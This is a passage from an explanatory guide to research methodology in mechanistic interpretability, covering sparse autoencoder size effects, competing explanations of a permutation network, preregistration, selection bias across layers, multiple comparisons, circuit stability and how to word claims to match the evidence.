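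Testing on new kinds of input also helps. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could use limited data to learn a map that works on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complex map on names absent from its training data, it scored poorly. An untrained network is again a useful control. The theorem is a strong argument against unrestricted maps, but a much weaker one against a linear map that works on new names and fails on an untrained network.

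### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

The choice of method also affects which features a researcher finds. The researcher sets the number of features in an SAE before training it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would find the model's own basic units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down into smaller ones.

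"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. When features from a larger SAE were inserted into a smaller one, some made the smaller SAE better at reproducing the activations, which showed that they carried information it had lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 features had nothing similar. Other inserted features made the reproduction worse, because the smaller SAE was then representing the same information twice. A researcher who fails to find a feature for some concept may therefore have used an SAE that was too small.

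Larger SAEs can combine existing features as well as add missing ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time. Training rewards SAEs for having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

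To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the feature directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it would be too strong to say that the larger SAE's features are only combinations.

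The study covered two language models and did not include very large SAEs. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether basic units exist, and recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Someone who reports that a model "has an Einstein feature" should at least give the size of the SAE and check whether the feature also appears in other SAEs.

### Two algorithms for the same network

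Two teams studied the same small network on the same task and published different algorithms for it. The network receives two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects and must output the single permutation equivalent to applying both in turn. There are 120 permutations, which make 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, trains networks on 40% of the pairs and tests them on the rest.

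Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two permutations. Their proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab), the matrix of the right answer.
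3. For each possible answer c, multiply this by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c is the right answer.

Scores calculated from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the logits, the loss on new pairs fell by 70%. They also reported finding the product matrix in the neurons' activations, and their ablations supported the explanation.

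Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 such networks and found that nearly all neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 2. One neuron, for example, helps to determine whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to place 5. The neuron's input is the number assigned to k minus the number assigned to j. In their example, the numbers for places 1 to 5 are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, so the input is zero only if k and j are the same place, in which case object 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron also outputs zero when its input is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Enough facts of this kind identify the whole permutation.

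Stander and colleagues also proved that a network that only counts shared cosets would produce logits that correlate with the matrix algorithm's scores, so the 84.8% fits both explanations. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number.

Stander and colleagues then tested consequences of their own explanation. If the neurons work in pairs because each one loses the negative totals, replacing negative totals with positive ones of the same size should not hurt performance. When they made this replacement, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. The researchers point out that the matrix explanation does not predict the lower loss. It doesn't clearly predict a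 higher loss either, so this result supports the coset explanation more than it refutes the matrix explanation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors that the network has learned. One of the main representations has five such vectors, and a permutation rearranges them just as it rearranges the five objects. This helps explain why each team found what it did, since the vectors belong to a representation and a coset specifies where one of them goes.

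They checked this explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the others in it. It then checks whether the real network is close enough to the idealised one to keep the right answer ahead. A false explanation can't produce a guarantee above the true accuracy. A vague explanation can raise a causal scrubbing score, but it doesn't help here because it gives the program no way to be faster than trying every pair.

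The program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that both were incomplete, although the result may depend partly on how Wu and colleagues converted them into programs. They describe their work only as a step towards unifying the two accounts.

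### What researchers can claim when explanations tie

The most cautious response is to claim only what all the surviving explanations have in common. After the first two papers on permutations, a careful reader could have accepted that the network's weights are concentrated on a few representations and that those weights matter for its accuracy. This claim is unlikely to be wrong, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, which both teams wanted to find. It also accounts only for explanations that somebody has thought of, and nobody comparing the first two would have listed the third.

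Researchers can also prefer the simplest explanation or the one that predicts the most. Simplicity did not single out one explanation of the XOR network, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks why anyone should dismiss a different algorithm for needing one more node. Training doesn't necessarily produce the mechanism that is easiest to describe. Successful predictions are better evidence, as the test with negative totals shows, but they help researchers choose between explanations only where those explanations predict different results. Researchers who then pick the simplest of the remaining explanations can no longer claim that they chose it based on the evidence.

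Another response is to accept that the choice of variables is partly the researcher's. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and they use whichever suits the problem. SAEs of different sizes may be similar, with one describing an input as "blue" and "square" and another as "blue square". Researchers who accept this can no longer say they have found the model's own units. This response is also easy to misuse. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong, and researchers can't defend both as descriptions of one mechanism.

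In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed judging interpretability by whether it helps with a measurable task. Nanda had co-written both the matrix explanation and the study of SAE sizes. Under this pragmatic approach, a researcher who wants to detect harmful requests can compare their detector with simpler methods and keep whatever works best. They don't have to settle which algorithm the model uses, so they avoid many of the disputes described here.

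This approach gives up some of the understanding that would help predict when a tool will fail. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful requests in a test because it responds to hostile wording. It will miss harmful requests that are worded politely. The researcher can add such requests to the test, but only if they have already thought of tone as a rival explanation.

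## Fixing the analysis in advance and wording the result

A researcher can pass almost any test by trying many versions of it. Ten layers, four metrics and three steering strengths give 120 results to choose from, and some will look good by chance. Readers who see only the best result can't tell how many others were tried. The usual safeguard is to explore freely, then fix every choice and run a final test on data not used in the exploration.

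### Exploring before testing

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) describes three stages that follow the choice of a problem. During exploration, researchers run many quick experiments to gain information and don't yet need a hypothesis. During understanding, they look for evidence for and against specific hypotheses until they are convinced. During distillation, they reduce the work to a few claims and build a case for a sceptical reader. Distillation requires stronger evidence because the reader is harder to convince and hasn't seen the small results that persuaded the researcher.

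Suppose a researcher notices during exploration that steering in layer 14 makes a model decline requests. The researcher formed the hypothesis from this observation, so the same observation can't also be used to test it. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda asks researchers to track which results came before they formed a claim and which came after, and gives more weight to predictions that later experiments confirm.

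He adds a warning from his own work on the permutation network, where he worked out the matrix algorithm before his team obtained its key evidence. He felt very confident when the evidence seemed to fit, but later researchers supported a different explanation. Predicting a result in advance prevents a researcher from fitting the explanation to the data, but it doesn't rule out a rival explanation that predicts the same result.

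### What to write down before the test

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the data. The invented refusal claim already names its site (layer 14, at the last token), its metric, a threshold of 30 percentage points and a sample of 500 requests. The plan should also settle the details that would otherwise leave room for choice:

- *Intervention.* The exact steering strength.
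- *Metric.* The judges' instructions, and a rule for cases where they disagree.
- *Threshold.* Whether the estimate or its whole 95% interval has to exceed 30 points.
- *Control.* Directions fitted to shuffled labels, and how many of them.
- *Sample size.* No requests added after a look at the results.

The sample size can decide the outcome. For the earlier difference of 35 points (38% against 3%), the 95% interval runs from about 30.5 to 39.5 with 500 requests, which is just above the threshold of 30. With 50 requests, it runs from about 21 to 49, so the true difference could be on either side of the threshold. A researcher who keeps adding requests and stops as soon as the whole interval is above 30 will sometimes pass by luck.

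It also helps to write the conclusions in advance. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a protocol with a prewritten claim for each possible outcome, including failure. The protocol file also contains the thresholds, test sets, seeds and statistics, and a digital fingerprint shows whether anyone later edited it. All three tests in the study's first stage failed, and the failures determined the design of the next stage.

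Two other recent projects show how fixing the analysis in advance helps readers. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and reports that two of the seven results it had named as refutations occurred. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Gemma and found the opposite. Without the plan, readers might have suspected that somebody had adjusted the analysis to produce a surprising result.

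*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues, despite some researchers' doubts, that preregistration matters more when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon. Since people could run the experiment first and register it afterwards, the paper says they should disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. This relies on honesty, because a researcher can still hide the pilots. Low cost also helps, because fresh test data is nearly free if a script generates the prompts. Even someone who explored without a plan can then write one and run a proper test.

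### Why the best layer looks better than it is

The simplest arrangement is to divide the data into three parts. Researchers can look at the *development* data as often as they like. They use the *selection* data to choose the layer, the steering strength and any other settings. They use the *test* data once, after fixing the whole method. If they change the method after seeing the test result, that data becomes development data, and they need a new test set.

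The three parts of the data should differ in whatever could make a result fail to generalise. Wang and colleagues generated their 100,000 sentences from only 15 templates, so a random split would put every template in all three parts. A researcher who wants to claim that a result holds for new wording should use some templates only in the test part.

Choosing the layer where an intervention works best inflates the measured effect. In an invented example, steering raises refusals by exactly 5 points in each of 12 layers, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of 12 such errors averages 1.63 standard deviations, so the best layer will appear to have an effect of about 9.9 points (5 + 1.63 × 3) but will average 5 on new data.

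*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for choosing the best of several candidate changes to a system, and it applies equally well to layers. If the errors average zero, the expected exaggeration is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average size of the largest error in standard deviations. In the example above, h² is 0. If the layers' true effects also had a standard deviation of 3, then σ would be 4.24 and h² would be 0.5. The best layer would probably be better than average, but its measured effect would still be about 3.5 points too high.

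*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates its score in models of brain recordings. When the layer was chosen on separate validation data, the best layer's score fell by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer had looked better than the model's output only because it was chosen on the test data. The advantage remained in 11 others, but the largest one also appeared in a network with random weights, so training didn't produce it.

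### Counting the comparisons

Suppose a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and calls a head important if its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose also that 10 heads really matter, and the test detects each of them 80% of the time.

| | Heads | Pass at p < 0.05 | Pass again on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that matter | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Heads that don't | 134 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of passing heads that don't matter | | 46% | 5% |

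Nearly half of the heads that pass the initial test are false discoveries. Even if none of the 144 heads mattered, about seven would be expected to pass at a threshold of 0.05. Repeating the test on new data removes most of the false discoveries but also loses one or two real ones. Dividing the threshold by 144 also reduces false discoveries, but it can miss heads with smaller effects.

Nanda recommends being sceptical of any exploratory result with a p-value above 0.001. Testing the 134 irrelevant heads at that threshold would produce about 0.13 false positives on average. He cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74% of findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Replication rates may be different in interpretability, but the expected number of false positives is still the threshold multiplied by the number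 of irrelevant comparisons. The comparisons also include every metric, prompt set and replacement value the researcher tried, even those left out of the paper.

### How much circuits vary

The circuit a researcher finds also depends on which examples they used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, like an average from a survey. They patched each connection between components in GPT-2 small to measure its effect, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. Most automatic searches save time by estimating these effects from gradients. With a common method of this kind, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

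This variation matters mainly for connections near the cut-off. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces an uncertainty of half the mean to 5% of the mean, so a connection with a large effect will almost always be included in the circuit. But small changes in the average can move many weaker connections across the cut-off, into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. They searched for circuits in three models and three tasks, changing the data each time:

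| Change to the data | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Examples drawn again at random from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.56 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.80 |

The low figure in the top row may partly reflect the resampling method. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original examples, so it carries less information than a new dataset of the same size.

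Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a year with a later one, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three. Their overlap was 0.086, and the difference in size meant it couldn't have exceeded 0.36. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on roughly 20% of prompts. This is good evidence that similar performance doesn't imply similar circuits.

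The overlap of 0.071 on the Mary-and-John task is less informative because those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and two poor circuits can be expected to differ.

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative. They point out that instability doesn't prove that a network has several equally valid explanations, since some of the instability may come from too little data.

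The overlap score also gives crucial and trivial connections equal weight, so it could be low even if a core set of connections appears in nearly every circuit. A researcher can check this by reporting how often each connection appears. If six connections appear in 98 of 100 circuits and thirty others each appear in about 40, the claim should cover the six.

### Thresholds that could not be missed

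Fixing a threshold in advance is useful only if the result could fail to meet it. In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer. The transformer reads sequences of brackets and outputs, at each position, the current bracket, how deeply it is nested, and whether the sequence is still valid.

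| What the explanation had to match | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| The network's weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Effects of patching each component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Effects of ablating each component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The explanation narrowly failed the test on outputs, and McCann reports this without lowering the passing threshold. The other three results look excellent, but McCann acknowledges that the explanation was bound to pass those tests. It consists of the trained network itself with a role attached to each part, so its weights match by definition. The method for predicting the effects of patching and ablation is mathematically equivalent to measuring them, apart from a small numerical error. Even the test on outputs compares the network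 with the right answers, so it gives little evidence about how the network reaches them.

The original plan used a different prediction method, which gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it after seeing this failure, for the sensible reason that it works badly on fully trained networks, but the replacement couldn't fail. The paper calls a change to the training method the project's "one deviation" from the plan, but it also reports changing the prediction method, the way of building the explanation, and the sample size for outputs, which fell from 100 million to 10 million. Readers therefore have reason to compare the plan with the paper.

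The tests became informative when McCann applied the explanation to four more networks, trained from different random seeds. Three of the four passed the test on outputs, but the predicted effects of ablating components correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though all five networks shared the same input and output weights. An explanation that assigns roles to particular components in one network may therefore not apply to another that behaves almost identically. McCann then proposed that the networks represent the same information in rotated coordinates. Because the failed tests prompted this idea, it needed new evidence, which McCann looked for in nine versions of Pythia-70m.

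### Disclosing the assumptions

An analysis plan can specify every number in advance and still leave out the conditions under which the measurement supports the claim. Lin and Liu checked whether 30 interpretability papers stated these conditions, called identification assumptions. None had a section on them. In 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders, researchers reported a validation score such as faithfulness instead of arguing why the evidence supports the causal claim.

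The evidence for these figures is weak. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is in the field. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, and an abstract can hardly show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. A smaller audit of ten papers, which included a search of the main text, is better evidence that papers lack such a section. It also found none, though six of the ten papers discussed some assumptions. Only one person did the coding for that audit.

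The coders also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.26 for whether a paper discloses assumptions and 0.43 for whether a score replaces them. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

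Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact counts. They ask researchers to follow five rules:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that connects the evidence to the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
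5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

One assumption behind the claim that v carries the decision to refuse is that steering doesn't simply confuse the model. The researcher could test this by checking whether the steered model still answers unrelated questions correctly. If it doesn't, the claim narrows to "this edit makes the model decline more often".

Lin and Liu consider three objections. Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that these researchers can avoid the rules by avoiding causal language. Others think formal disclosure is premature, and Lin and Liu answer that the rules don't impose any particular theory of causation. The most serious objection is that authors will paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell real assumptions from filler, which is a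 lot to ask of them. The fourth rule probably helps most here, because a test is harder to copy from another paper than a list is.

### Matching the sentence to the evidence

Nanda distinguishes claims by the evidence they need. "We found at least one example" needs one trustworthy case, "this generally happens" needs tests across many contexts, and "this is always true" needs a guarantee. Researchers can also hedge a claim or limit it to particular situations. When they illustrate a general claim with examples, they should choose some at random, since hand-picked ones show only that good examples exist.

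The sentences in the table are invented examples, but the 87% figure for the Mary-and-John circuit is real. Each sentence is worded for a case where the researcher ran the relevant controls and the result held on new data.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | Overstatement to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats the same probe on untrained networks | "Training made refusal easier to read from layer 14" | "The model uses this information to refuse" |
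| A feature's label predicts its activity on new text | "In this SAE, the feature is active mainly on refusals, at all the strengths we tested" | "We found the model's refusal feature" |
| Ablation lowers the score | "Replacing this head's output with its average lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on these sentences" | "This head chooses the name" |
| Ablation has no clear effect | "We found no effect larger than 0.1 from this edit" | "This head does nothing" |
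| A patch from a matched prompt restores the answer | "This activation is enough to restore the answer, given what the two prompts share" | "The model stores the answer here" |
| Steering beats random and shuffled-label directions | "Adding v raises refusals on these requests more than comparable directions do" | "v is the model's decision to refuse" |
| A circuit reproduces the behaviour | "With the other heads mean-ablated, these 26 keep 87% of the average logit difference" | "These 26 heads are the complete mechanism" |
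| Swapping an intermediate value gives the predicted outputs | "This algorithm predicts 95% of the outputs that should change" | "The network runs this algorithm" |
| Rival explanations predict different results, and one prediction succeeds | "The results fit the refusal explanation and contradict harmfulness and tone" | "We have ruled out every other explanation" |

A reviewer can check most of this with a few questions:

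- What result would have counted against the central claim, and could the experiment have produced it?
- Which choices did the researchers make before they saw the test data, and where did they record them?
- How many layers, components, metrics and prompts did they try?
- What does the same procedure give when they remove or shuffle the variable they name?
- Does the result survive new examples, another training seed and other reasonable settings?
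- Which rival explanation fits all the reported results?
- Do the title and abstract claim more than the strongest experiment supports?
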